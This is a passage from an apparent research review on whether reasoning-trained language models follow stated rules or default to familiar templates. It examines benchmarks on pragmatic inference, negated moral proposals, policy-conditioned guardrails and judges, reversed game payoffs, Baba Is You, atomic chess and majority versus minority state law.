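| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, chain-of-thought prompt | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought prompt | 25.0% | 92.9% |

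In both pairs, the non-reasoning model was closer to everyday judgement. All four reasoning models got everything right on the four patterns where the two labels agree, so the difference isn't because they were worse at the task in general.

Their chains of thought suggest how they reached the formal answers. The thinking Qwen3 model had to judge whether the premise that the Eiffel Tower isn't in London implies that if the tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. It replaced the sentences with P and Q, rewrote "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q", and answered "yes". Its non-reasoning counterpart had to judge whether "You ought to recycle the bottle" implies that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. It noted the formal rule in passing but answered "no", because nothing in the premise supports incineration.

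A chain of thought alone doesn't account for the formal preference. Ozeki and colleagues score this preference as the share of formal answers minus the share of everyday answers on the six disputed patterns, so +1 means always formal and −1 means always everyday. A chain-of-thought prompt raised the non-reasoning Qwen3 model's score from −0.45 to −0.27, about a fifth of the way to the thinking version's +0.45. OLMo Instruct's score barely changed, from −0.14 to −0.12, while OLMo Think scored +0.36. Llama's score fell from −0.29 to −0.41. OLMo Instruct's scores are close to zero partly because it often answered "undetermined", on 44% of the disputed items without a chain of thought and on 20% with one.

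### "Some", "or" and longer thinking

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of thinking by keeping each model's weights fixed and varying how much it thinks before it answers. It tests 40 open models and seven closed ones on inferences that speakers normally intend but don't state. Someone who says "Some students passed" usually means that not all of them did, and "or" usually means "not both". Logically, however, "some" is compatible with "all", and "or" with "both".

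In a typical item, a speaker says that some teenagers criticize Guy, and the model must say whether the speaker believes that not all of them do. "Yes" is the everyday reading and "no" is the literal one. Thinking lowered the share of everyday readings in Qwen3-8B by 28.2 points for "some" and 36.4 for "or", and in Qwen3-32B by 51.3 and 46.5 points. GPT-5 has no setting that turns thinking off, but raising its effort from minimal to high lowered the shares by 20.6 and 18.8 points. Of the 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal on at least one of the two words, and four became less literal. DeepSeek V4, tested separately through an interface, also read "some" less literally with thinking on.

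Thinking made the models more literal in some cases, but it also improved Qwen3-8B's interpretation of indirect answers by 17.5 points. An example of an indirect answer is saying that work has been boring when asked about wanting a new challenge. The literal shift was strongest for words that have a standard meaning in logic textbooks, which fits the idea of a formal template. Modal verbs fit this idea less well, because the models' readings of them shifted less consistently even though they also have a standard treatment in logic.

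To see when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut the chain of thought at several points and made the model answer immediately. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that used the everyday reading of "some" rose from 35.8% with an empty chain to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end. For Qwen3-32B, the share fell without rising first. However, a forced answer shows what the partial chain leads the model to say, which may not be what it would have answered on its own at that point.

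They also reversed the question by asking whether the speaker's statement leaves it open that not all of the teenagers criticize Guy. This makes "no" the everyday answer and "yes" the literal one. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b still became more literal about "some" with more thinking, by 31.7 and 11.7 points. But Qwen3-8B became less literal by 22.7 points, from a starting point near zero. Thinking had made it answer "no" more often to both questions, so part of its original shift was a preference for "no". Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer "yes" more often, which mostly explains why its everyday readings rose by 19.2 points under the original question and fell by 13.0 under the reversed one.

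In a third format, models judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, with "yes", "not necessarily" and "no" as the main options. The literal answer here is "not necessarily", so a general preference for "no" can't produce it. Qwen3-8B again became more literal, by 34.0 points on "some", and 21 of 24 models shifted the same way on at least one word. This makes the literal shift more credible, but the word "follows" is more likely to prompt a formal answer than a question about the speaker's beliefs is.

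The shift comes from different kinds of training in different models. When OLMo 3 had to answer without thinking, it gave the everyday reading of "some" 75.6% of the time as a base model and 39.7% after fine-tuning on chains of thought. After reinforcement learning on maths from the same base model, the figure was 78.2%. In Tülu 3, another model family, the drop came from preference tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. A Qwen model's figure rose from 41.0% to 85.9% after training on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought.

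### A stated rule or a new template?

These results may show that reasoning training makes models pay closer attention to the question. The word "follows" has a strict meaning, and a model that applies it strictly relies less on what people usually mean. Alternatively, strict logic may have become the model's usual response to anything that looks like an inference problem. The model would then translate "some" and "or" into symbols regardless of what the prompt required, just as a weaker model matches words.

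If a prompt doesn't say whether to use strict logic or everyday meaning, a model that always applies a formal template and a model that can follow either standard are both expected to give formal answers, so the prompt can't separate them. A rule-polarity test can, if the rule it reverses is the standard itself. The test presents the same argument twice, once with instructions to use strict logic and once with instructions to use everyday meaning. A model with a formal template fails under the everyday-meaning instructions.

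Ozeki and colleagues tested models with both sets of instructions, and the next table gives the results on the six disputed patterns. They don't report joint accuracy, so the last column shows its possible range, based on the two accuracies. The non-reasoning models received a chain-of-thought prompt.

| Model | Correct under formal instructions | Correct under everyday instructions | Gap in points | Possible joint accuracy |
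|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 thinking | 99.4% | 75.6% | 23.8 | 75.0–75.6% |
| Qwen3 instruct | 97.5% | 80.3% | 17.2 | 77.8–80.3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 92.5% | 74.7% | 17.8 | 67.2–74.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 91.9% | 64.2% | 27.7 | 56.1–64.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.2% | 51.4% | 47.8 | 50.6–51.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.2% | 48.9% | 48.3 | 46.1–48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.6% | 75.3% | −31.7 | 18.9–43.6% |

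When the prompt stated which standard to use, the matched pairs no longer differed in a consistent direction. The thinking version of Qwen3 did slightly worse than its partner, and the thinking version of OLMo did better. Most of the thinking versions' formal preference under the neutral prompt was therefore a default that instructions could override. The two gpt-oss models seem much more reliant on a template, since they gave the formal answer about half the time even when told to answer as people naturally would. Llama did the opposite, often giving the everyday answer when told to use strict logic.

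The gaps probably overstate how much the models rely on the formal template, because the everyday instructions are harder to follow. The model has to predict what people would infer, and its prediction has to match a label that the researchers took from the literature on logic and linguistics. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the items against human judgements at scale. Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements, for instance over whether "It might be raining" implies that it might not be.

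A speaker's knowledge gives a clearer reason to prefer one reading. "Some" suggests "not all" if the speaker has checked every object, but not if the speaker has checked only a few. In such scenarios, Kou and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's readings differed by 84.0 points between full and partial knowledge at low effort and by 62.5 points at high effort. More thinking made this model less responsive to the context, which is hard to explain as closer attention to the problem.

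*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) supports the favourable interpretation. It tested models on modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". In one version of modal logic, called T, whatever is necessary is true, but in a weaker version, called K, this doesn't follow. The test keeps the formula fixed and reverses the correct answer by changing the stated semantics. Without reasoning, four of five models scored between 2.5% and 25.0% on the central set of problems. Turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 4.4% to 88.1% with the same prompts.

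That is a large gain in following a stated rule, and a template for one familiar logic couldn't produce it. But both sides of each pair use formal logic, so a model could do well here and still read ordinary language too formally. A tester could settle this by defining the everyday reading as precisely as the logical one. One prompt would state that "some" means "at least one, possibly all", and the other that it means "at least one, but not all". If thinking raised accuracy under both definitions in the same model, then thinking would be making that model more sensitive to stated rules. If thinking raised accuracy under the logical definition and lowered it under the everyday one, the model would be using formal logic as a template.

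## Prohibitions and content policies that change the verdict

A prohibition is easier to state precisely than the everyday meaning of "some". When "he should do it" becomes "he should not do it", a model that takes in the "not" has to respond differently. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reported that many models don't, although its test measures something a little different from following a rule. Tests that use content policies, which set out what a model should allow and block, come closer to measuring that.

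### Agreeing with "should not"

Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas from medicine, finance, law, business, education, science and the military. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. After each dilemma, the model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which came in four versions, two with "not" and two without. Agreeing that the repairman should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. A consistent model endorses the act equally often in all four versions.

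| Version of the proposal | 8 US commercial models | 4 Chinese commercial models | 4 small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 25% | 37% | 24% |
| They should not do it | 34% | 21% | 77% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it requires the act | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it requires the act | 57% | 44% | 100% |

The word "not" had almost no effect on the answers of the open models, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters. As a group, they agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, a pattern that a plain preference for the word "disagree" would also produce. Their endorsement rate for "should not" is 77% because disagreeing with a prohibition counts as endorsing the act. That rate makes the models look as if they read a prohibition as a permission, but the "not" didn't make them more favourable to the act.

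More oddly, the US models were scored as endorsing the robbery 40% of the time for "should rob" and 98% for "should not rob". They probably often wrote "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery, and the scoring counted this as approval. In a later version of the paper, Elkins and Chun compared the scores with human readings of the responses and found that the scoring over-counts endorsement by 38%. For the fourth version of the proposal, 45.6% of the apparent endorsements came with reasoning that opposed or refused the act. In the human readings, genuine endorsement of the negated proposals was between 32% and 36% in every group, so most of the difference between the groups disappears.

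The test also contains no rule for a model to follow. "They should not rob the store" is an opinion to assess, and the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so one can't calculate standard or reversed accuracy. Elkins and Chun now describe their finding as instability in the opinions models express, and say they did not test whether models obey prohibitions.

The audit tested xAI's Grok 4.1 both with and without reasoning. Its sensitivity index is a model's highest endorsement rate across the four versions minus its lowest. In the corrected analysis, Grok scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. This is weak evidence that reasoning made Grok's answers more consistent, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the index is imprecise with so few dilemmas. For example, the corrected estimate for Gemini 3 Flash is 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.36. A low index doesn't prove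 understanding, since random answers would also score close to zero.

The answer format probably widened the gap between the two Groks. Models had to give their decision before their explanation, so only a model with its own chain of thought could deliberate before deciding. A chain-of-thought prompt might have given the non-reasoning version some of the same benefit.

### Deleting the clause that the text violates

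The policy-removal test in *LPG* gives the model rules but deletes only the clause that a text violates, which should change the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and its thinking version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for checking text against user-supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

The two Qwen results come close to a controlled comparison. The models are from the same family, are the same size, and judged the same texts under the same policies with the same deletions, so differences between model makers or test items can't explain the 18-point difference. It is unclear how the two models differ, because *LPG* calls the second one both "Qwen3-4B (Thinking)" and "Qwen3-4B-Thinking". If the second is a separately trained model and not a thinking mode of the first, its extra training is part of the difference between the models.

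Deleting a rule is a weaker test than reversing it. A reversed rule explicitly requires the new verdict, whereas after a deletion the model has to infer the verdict from the remaining clauses. It can get the verdict right just by finding no clause that matches, without following any rule that goes against its habits. The same model might still block a message that a clause expressly permits.

Deletion also tests changes in only one direction, from "unsafe" to "safe", so a general lean towards "safe" can distort the score in a way that depends on which cases count. Suppose 100 texts each violate a clause, and a lenient model flags 40 and passes the other 60. After the deletions, it changes 30 of its 40 "unsafe" verdicts to "safe".

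| Way of counting | Score |
|---|---|
| All texts that end up "safe" | 90% |
| Changed verdicts, out of the texts first flagged | 75% |
| Changed verdicts, out of all violating texts | 30% |

A model that always answered "safe" would get 100% on the first count and zero on the third, so leniency greatly raises the first score and lowers the third. *LPG* describes its measure as the share of violating samples whose verdict correctly flips to "safe", which fits the second or third count better than the first.

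With the whole policy list removed, all three models did default to "safe" most of the time, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. The F1 score combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With the full list, F1 was 26.9% for Qwen3-4B, 55.1% for the thinking version and 56.6% for DynaGuard. The thinking version was better than Qwen3-4B at judging violations with the clause present, and it dropped its objection more often once the clause was gone. Answering "safe" more often would be unlikely to produce both results.

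DynaGuard matched the thinking model's F1 score, but it kept most of its verdicts after the relevant clause was removed. It seems to have learned what violations usually look like, a surface template that works well as long as the policy forbids the usual things. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the clauses, while the thinking model's stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard had these problems despite having twice as many parameters as the Qwen models.

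### Reversing a judge's criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reverses the grading criteria in HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Clinicians wrote the original criteria, such as whether a response names the right kind of drug and starting dose. A judge model reads the conversation, the response and a criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations, had another model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite, and checked the rewrites by hand.

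The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the pairs when the responses came from a Gemma model and 32.2% when they came from a Llama model. Qwen3-4B's rate in the deletion test was much higher, at 64%, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may be right. A response that never mentions a certain drug meets neither "recommends the drug" nor "advises against the drug", so a judge should reject it under both criteria. The verdict should change in every pair only if each reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original, and a rewriting model won't always produce an exact negation.

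The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same. Bagaria and colleagues gave the judge one response written to satisfy a criterion and another written to violate it, and the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. So part of its failure under reversed criteria comes from poor judging in general. But simple classifiers that saw only a criterion's text predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance, which suggests that the judge also relies on a template linking a criterion's wording to a usual verdict, regardless of the response. The study tested no reasoning models, so it remains unclear whether a chain of thought would weaken that link.

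### One image under several policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested image guardrails with thinking on and off, using a score that a model can't raise by being lenient. Their benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 265 images, so each image appears under seven or eight sets of policies on average. Each set has one policy for each of seven categories, including nudity, violence and privacy, and the model has to block the image if any of the seven forbids it. For example, one nudity policy permits exposed bodies in medical or educational contexts, while a strict family policy blocks them everywhere.

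To get the correct answers, the researchers had three vision models describe the features of each image and took the majority description. Fixed rules then turned the features into a verdict for each policy. This separates what an image shows from whether a policy allows it.

The paired score is joint accuracy on prompts with the same image but opposite correct verdicts, averaged over groups that share an image and a category. A model that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

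| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 52.3% | 47.4% | 4.4% | 0.09 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | On | 62.8% | 31.6% | 17.8% | 20.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Off | 60.2% | 48.1% | 18.6% | 0.12 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | On | 67.2% | 52.4% | 29.8% | 13.1 s |

With thinking off, the smaller model got about half of the individual prompts right but almost none of the pairs. It must usually have given an image the same verdict under both policies, as one would expect from a model that recognises risky images but ignores the policy. Thinking raised the paired score by 13.4 points in this model and by 11.2 points in the larger one. Both models therefore followed the policy better with thinking on, but they still got at least one side of most pairs wrong.

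Thinking also made the smaller model more lenient. Its accuracy rose but its F1 score fell, and together the two scores imply that it correctly blocked the image in about 9% of all prompts with thinking on, compared with about 24% with thinking off. In a deletion test, passing more images could have looked like better rule-following. In this test, passing more images would by itself have lowered the paired score, so the model's remaining blocks must have depended much more on the policy.

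Other results in the same paper suggest that a long chain of thought is a fairly inefficient way to achieve this. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a guardrail trained to reason before giving its verdict, had a paired score of 10.5%. Its F1 score was a respectable 57.9%, so it could often recognise risky images but seldom adjusted to the policy. Gemini 3 Flash did best among the existing models, at 50.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 45.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 18.8%. Song and colleagues don't report results for these three models with thinking on and off, so their scores can't be attributed to thinking.

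Song and colleagues then trained guardrails from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had scored 4.8%. The labels in the training examples depended on the policies in the prompt, and the researchers shuffled the policies' order and names so that the model couldn't rely on either. After this first stage, a version that answered directly had a paired score of 70.3%, while a version trained to think first had 50.9%. The direct version also led on policies left out of training, by 57.5% to 41.4%. The best guardrail reached 72.1% after a second stage of training on matched pairs, in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it.

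So a model can follow a changed policy without a chain of thought if its training makes the policy matter. Without such training, thinking gives only limited help. Human judges scored 88% on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other, which suggests that unclear images and debatable labels explain only a small part of the models' errors.

### Rewrites that should change nothing

A model that reacted to any change in a policy's wording could also do well on some of these tests. The stress test by Weng and colleagues measures this opposite error by rewording policies without changing their meaning. One rewrite makes substitutions such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". Another moves the exceptions from the individual clauses to the front of the policy. The table gives the extra changes in percentage points above the plain rerun. Its last column gives the share of verdicts that changed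 when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

| Judge | Changes on a plain rerun | Extra changes with synonyms | Extra changes with exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

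The synonyms had a clear effect only on Gemini 3 Flash, and "is prohibited from" may not have caused it. The worked example of this rewrite also changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent". The annotators accepted such rewrites as equivalent, but a judge might reasonably distinguish authorization from consent.

Moving the exceptions affected the judges' verdicts more. In one case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but a judge called the record unsafe on every rerun. When the exceptions were moved to the front, the judge called it safe, although none of them applied. The second verdict appears to be right, so an unwarranted change in verdict can correct a mistake that a perfectly stable judge would repeat.

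Switching from a strict to a lenient policy does not fully reverse the rule. Both policies cover the same kinds of conduct, but the strict one includes an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one an instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Weng and colleagues also drew the cases from a sample that was half ambiguous by design. A judge could therefore change many verdicts by following the instruction about doubtful cases, without reading the rest of the policy closely.

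GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge, had the best combination of results. It changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient, all in the expected direction, and the harmless rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than a rerun did. The stress test doesn't compare thinking on with thinking off, so the result could equally come from the model's size or other training.

### A correct observation and a reversed rule

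In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether negation itself makes judges change their verdicts when a rule's meaning stays the same. The judges assessed support dialogues against 12 criteria for the helper's behaviour. Each criterion had an affirmative and a negated wording with the same meaning, plus another pair that stated the requirement once with a condition and once with an exception. Every wording was available in Korean and English. The six main judges were inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning turned off or set to the lowest level.

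With the Korean criteria, between 3.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 24.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) of same-meaning pairs got different verdicts on 144 short constructed dialogues. With the English criteria, the range was 2.8% to 10.1%. If the two wordings are equivalent, at least one verdict in each such pair must be wrong. This assumption of equivalence is a weak point of the study because Claude drafted all the material and no human reviewed it before the tests. Some Korean negations may be awkward or ambiguous, and the Claude judges may have had an advantage with text from a related model.

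Writing before giving a verdict may help. When the judges gave a reason first, agreement between models from different providers rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean criteria and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran with reasoning for reference, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated Korean wordings in only 3.5% of the constructed cases, and never in English. But Opus is a larger model, and 9.5% of its verdicts are missing, mostly because it used up its output limit. Han and Kim therefore don't attribute its consistency to reasoning.

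Claude Haiku 4.5 made a plain error even though it gave a reason for its verdict. One criterion required the counsellor to end with a summary. Its negated Korean version meant "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing", which requires the same thing through two negatives. The counsellor did end with a summary, and Haiku answered "met" for both English wordings and the affirmative Korean one. For the negated Korean wording it answered "violated", giving as its reason that the counsellor had summarised the conversation. In 25 cases on this criterion, a judge gave the same verdict for both English wordings but different verdicts for the two Korean ones. In 23 of those cases, the verdict for the negated Korean wording differed from the other three. Haiku had already found the summary, so it needed to work out what the two negatives required rather than study the dialogue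 for longer.

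## Reversed payoffs in games and minority rules in law

A reversed content policy states which verdict the model should give. Reversed payoffs in a game are less direct, because the model has to work out the better move from the numbers. Well-known games also come with well-known advice, which a model can repeat without using the numbers.

### A prisoner's dilemma with swapped payoffs

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect, and their choices together determine their sentences. The reversed version swaps "cooperate" and "defect" in the rules and changes nothing else. The table gives the years that prisoner A serves.

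| A's choice | Standard, B cooperates | Standard, B defects | Reversed, B cooperates | Reversed, B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In a single round of the standard game, A does better by defecting, whatever B does (0 years instead of 1, or 3 instead of 5). In the reversed game, A does better by cooperating (3 years instead of 5, or 0 instead of 1).

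In Ong's prompts, the game is repeated, which complicates the choice. In the standard game, two players who always defect each serve 3 years per round, while two who always cooperate each serve 1. Tit for tat, a popular strategy, therefore opens with "cooperate" and then copies the other player's last move. In the reversed game, both players get the 1-year sentence only if both defect, so tit for tat has to open with "defect".

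Either opening move is defensible, so neither version has a single correct answer. But a player who prefers one move in the standard game should choose the other word in the reversed game. A model that outputs "cooperate" both times makes the generous move in one game and the selfish move in the other. Ong ran each prompt 20 times and recorded how often the model defected in the first round. Each cell below gives the rate in the standard game, then the rate in the reversed game.

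| Model | Game named in the prompt | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompt | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, direct answer | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, chain-of-thought prompt | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |

Neither model ever adapted when the prompt named the game. In their chains of thought, both models recommended tit for tat and its usual opening. Removing the name but keeping the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect" helped only GPT-4o. Both models adapted when the prompt instead described players who choose X or Y and lose dollars.

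In the last two columns, the chain-of-thought prompt halved GPT-4o's response to the reversal when the familiar words were present, but made the response complete when they were absent. The drop was from 14 defections to 7, which is too small a sample to rely on. Still, it fits the idea that a chain of thought can follow a template throughout if the wording suggests one.

One of these GPT-4o chains correctly gives the new sentences of 3 years each for mutual cooperation and 1 year each for mutual defection, but it also includes the standard game's rule that a lone defector goes free while the cooperator serves 5 years. Ong attributes the choice to cooperate to this mistake. But under that mixture of rules, defecting gives a shorter sentence whatever the other player does, so the mistake should have made "defect" the more likely answer. The usual advice about the game is a more likely cause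 of the choice to cooperate.

Ong tested two non-reasoning models from 2024, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, so the results can't show whether reasoning training would have helped.

Neutral wording doesn't always help, either. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B how often each player should choose each move in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The model solved all the textbook games. On unnamed games with random payoffs, it solved 34% of those with two moves per player and 2% of those with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Picking the move with the least bad worst case would have solved 72% of the two-move games. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success on the two-move games from 34% to 10%.

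Familiar names helped here because the payoffs were the usual ones, so a remembered answer was right. Neutral wording removes the template, but the model must still be able to do the calculation. Ong's game only requires comparing a few small numbers, which is much easier than finding the right mixture of moves.

### A game with movable rules

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are blocks of text on the board, such as "WALL IS STOP". The player can push the blocks apart to cancel a rule or line them up to make a new one. If the blocks read "LAVA IS SAFE", lava is harmless, and if they read "WALL IS YOU", the player controls the walls. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game in *Code over Words* to test whether models follow rules that contradict the usual meanings of words.

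Xu and colleagues first tested the models without having them play. In 45 situations, mostly with odd rules, they measured the probability that a model gave to each possible next move. The score is the probability of the move that the rules require minus the probability of the move that the usual meaning suggests, so a negative score means that the model favored the usual meaning. They presented the rules either in a sentence or in code-like notation that assigns "You" to "Wall".

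| Model | Size | Score with rules in words | Score with rules as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia | 12B | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 | 1B | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | −0.183 | 0.290 |

The score falls as the models get larger in all three families when the rules are written in words. Xu and colleagues attribute this to larger models having learned stronger associations, such as the one between lava and danger, which interfere with the stated rule. The score rises with size when the rules are written as code. They argue that code strips the words of their associations, so the model can apply the rule without this interference.

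But the word "Wall" still appears in the code, so the associations can't be entirely gone. Code may help because programs routinely assign arbitrary values to names, so "Wall is You" is an ordinary statement in code. This would also fit the trouble models had with code when Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of "+" and "−", since those symbols mean the same thing in nearly every program.

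The smallest models' scores do not show that they follow rules best. A model that has not learned what lava is has no habit to overcome, and a model with 160 million parameters is too small to have much skill at puzzles. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's score of 0.484 is harder to explain, since it is by far the highest in the table. A bias toward one direction, such as "right", could produce it if that direction was correct in many of the 45 situations. Separate scores for ordinary rules would help rule this out, but the table does not include them.

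Larger models also didn't do worse when they had to play. The next table gives the share of levels solved among the 45 with ordinary rules and the 45 with rules that contradict the usual meanings. The models either listed their moves directly or wrote a program to solve the level.

| Player | Moves, ordinary rules | Moves, odd rules | Program, ordinary rules | Program, odd rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
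| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 2.2% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 13.3% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 13.3% | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.2% | 13.3% | 71.1% | 31.1% |
| Humans | 95.6% | 82.2% | – | – |

The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one in every column, so the finding that larger models do worse applies to their immediate next-move probabilities but doesn't carry over to solving whole levels.

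DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini all wrote thinking text before answering, so this is one of the few tests here of reasoning models against a stated rule. When listing moves, Claude and Gemini did far better than the Qwen models on ordinary levels, but they scored 44 and 49 points lower on odd ones. They also thought for longer on the odd levels, with Claude's average rising from about 1,200 tokens to 3,300 and Gemini's from 1,400 to 2,100. DeepSeek reached its limit of 16,000 tokens on the odd levels, so its score there may be too low. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-72B solved 20.0% of the odd levels, slightly more than any of the three reasoning models.

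Some of the drop probably comes from difficulty. A player who controls every wall has more to keep track of than one controlling a single character, and human scores fell too, by 13 points. But the models' drop is over three times as large, and writing a program more than doubled all three reasoning models' scores on odd levels. The non-reasoning Qwen2.5-72B gained even more from this and scored well above them.

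Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 pairs in which the same board appears under contradictory rules, such as "WALL IS STOP" and "WALL IS PASS". The model wrote a program that simulated the game, and an ordinary search algorithm then found the moves. This solved 75.6% of the odd levels, compared with 60.0% after standard fine-tuning. On ordinary levels the gap was smaller, at 93.3% compared with 88.9%. The search algorithm accounts for much of the high totals, but both versions used it, so the 15.6-point gain on odd levels comes from training on the contradictory pairs.

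### Chess with exploding captures

Atomic chess uses the same board and notation as normal chess, but a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 200 positions under both sets of rules. In every position, the best move in normal chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess.

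The models' moves lowered their chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under normal ones. More reasoning effort reduced this gap but didn't close it. Performance fell sharply when the prompt didn't include the atomic rules, so the models made some use of the stated rules.

The size of the ratio partly reflects the choice of positions. Co and Konuganti selected only positions that contain a trap for a player who follows normal chess habits under atomic rules, but they didn't require a matching trap under normal rules. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* presents this filter as a way to measure the worst case instead of the average. The effect was hidden without the filter, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the models are just worse at atomic chess in general.

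In some chains of thought, a model works out that a move is bad because of the explosion and then plays it anyway. DeepSeek R1 made much the same error with the car wash question, but here the error recurs across a systematic test. A longer explanation of the rule would be unlikely to help in such cases, because the model has already applied the rule correctly to the move.

### Majority, minority and imaginary law

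American states often answer the same legal question differently, so testers can use conflicting rules that real courts apply. Doyle and Tucker, in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, compared majority rules, which most states have adopted, with minority rules, which few have, and hypothetical rules, which none have. They covered damages, hearsay and agreements not to compete with a former employer. For each subject they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts in which the choice of rule changes the outcome.

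Most states would enforce a worker's reasonable promise not to join a local competitor for a year, but California generally would not. An imaginary state might enforce it only against people who had worked for the employer for at least seven years. The prompt states which rule to apply, so a model that applies it should do about equally well under all three rules.

The design uses the number of states that follow a rule as a rough measure of how often the rule appears in training data. The majority rule is the standard condition and the minority rule is the reversed one. The hypothetical rule provides a comparison for which the model can't have memorised an answer. If a model scored 90% on majority rules, 80% on hypothetical ones and 70% on minority ones, the polarity gap would be 20 points. Ten of those points would be the advantage of a familiar rule over a new one, and the other ten would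 be an extra disadvantage of the minority rule.

Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on hypothetical ones. Familiarity alone can't explain this order, because models would then do worst on hypothetical rules, which no training text about real law contains. Doyle and Tucker suggest that the more common rule interferes with the less common one.

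This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a hypothetical rule can contradict the majority rule just as much as a minority rule can. Perhaps a minority rule sounds enough like the familiar law that the model gives the majority answer, while a strange rule makes it rely on the prompt. Or the invented rules may be easier to apply than real ones, which courts and legislatures did not design for testing. The abstract doesn't give separate results for reasoning-trained and non-reasoning models, so we can't tell from it whether a long chain of thought makes a model less likely to default to the majority rule.

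### Inferring a rule instead of applying one

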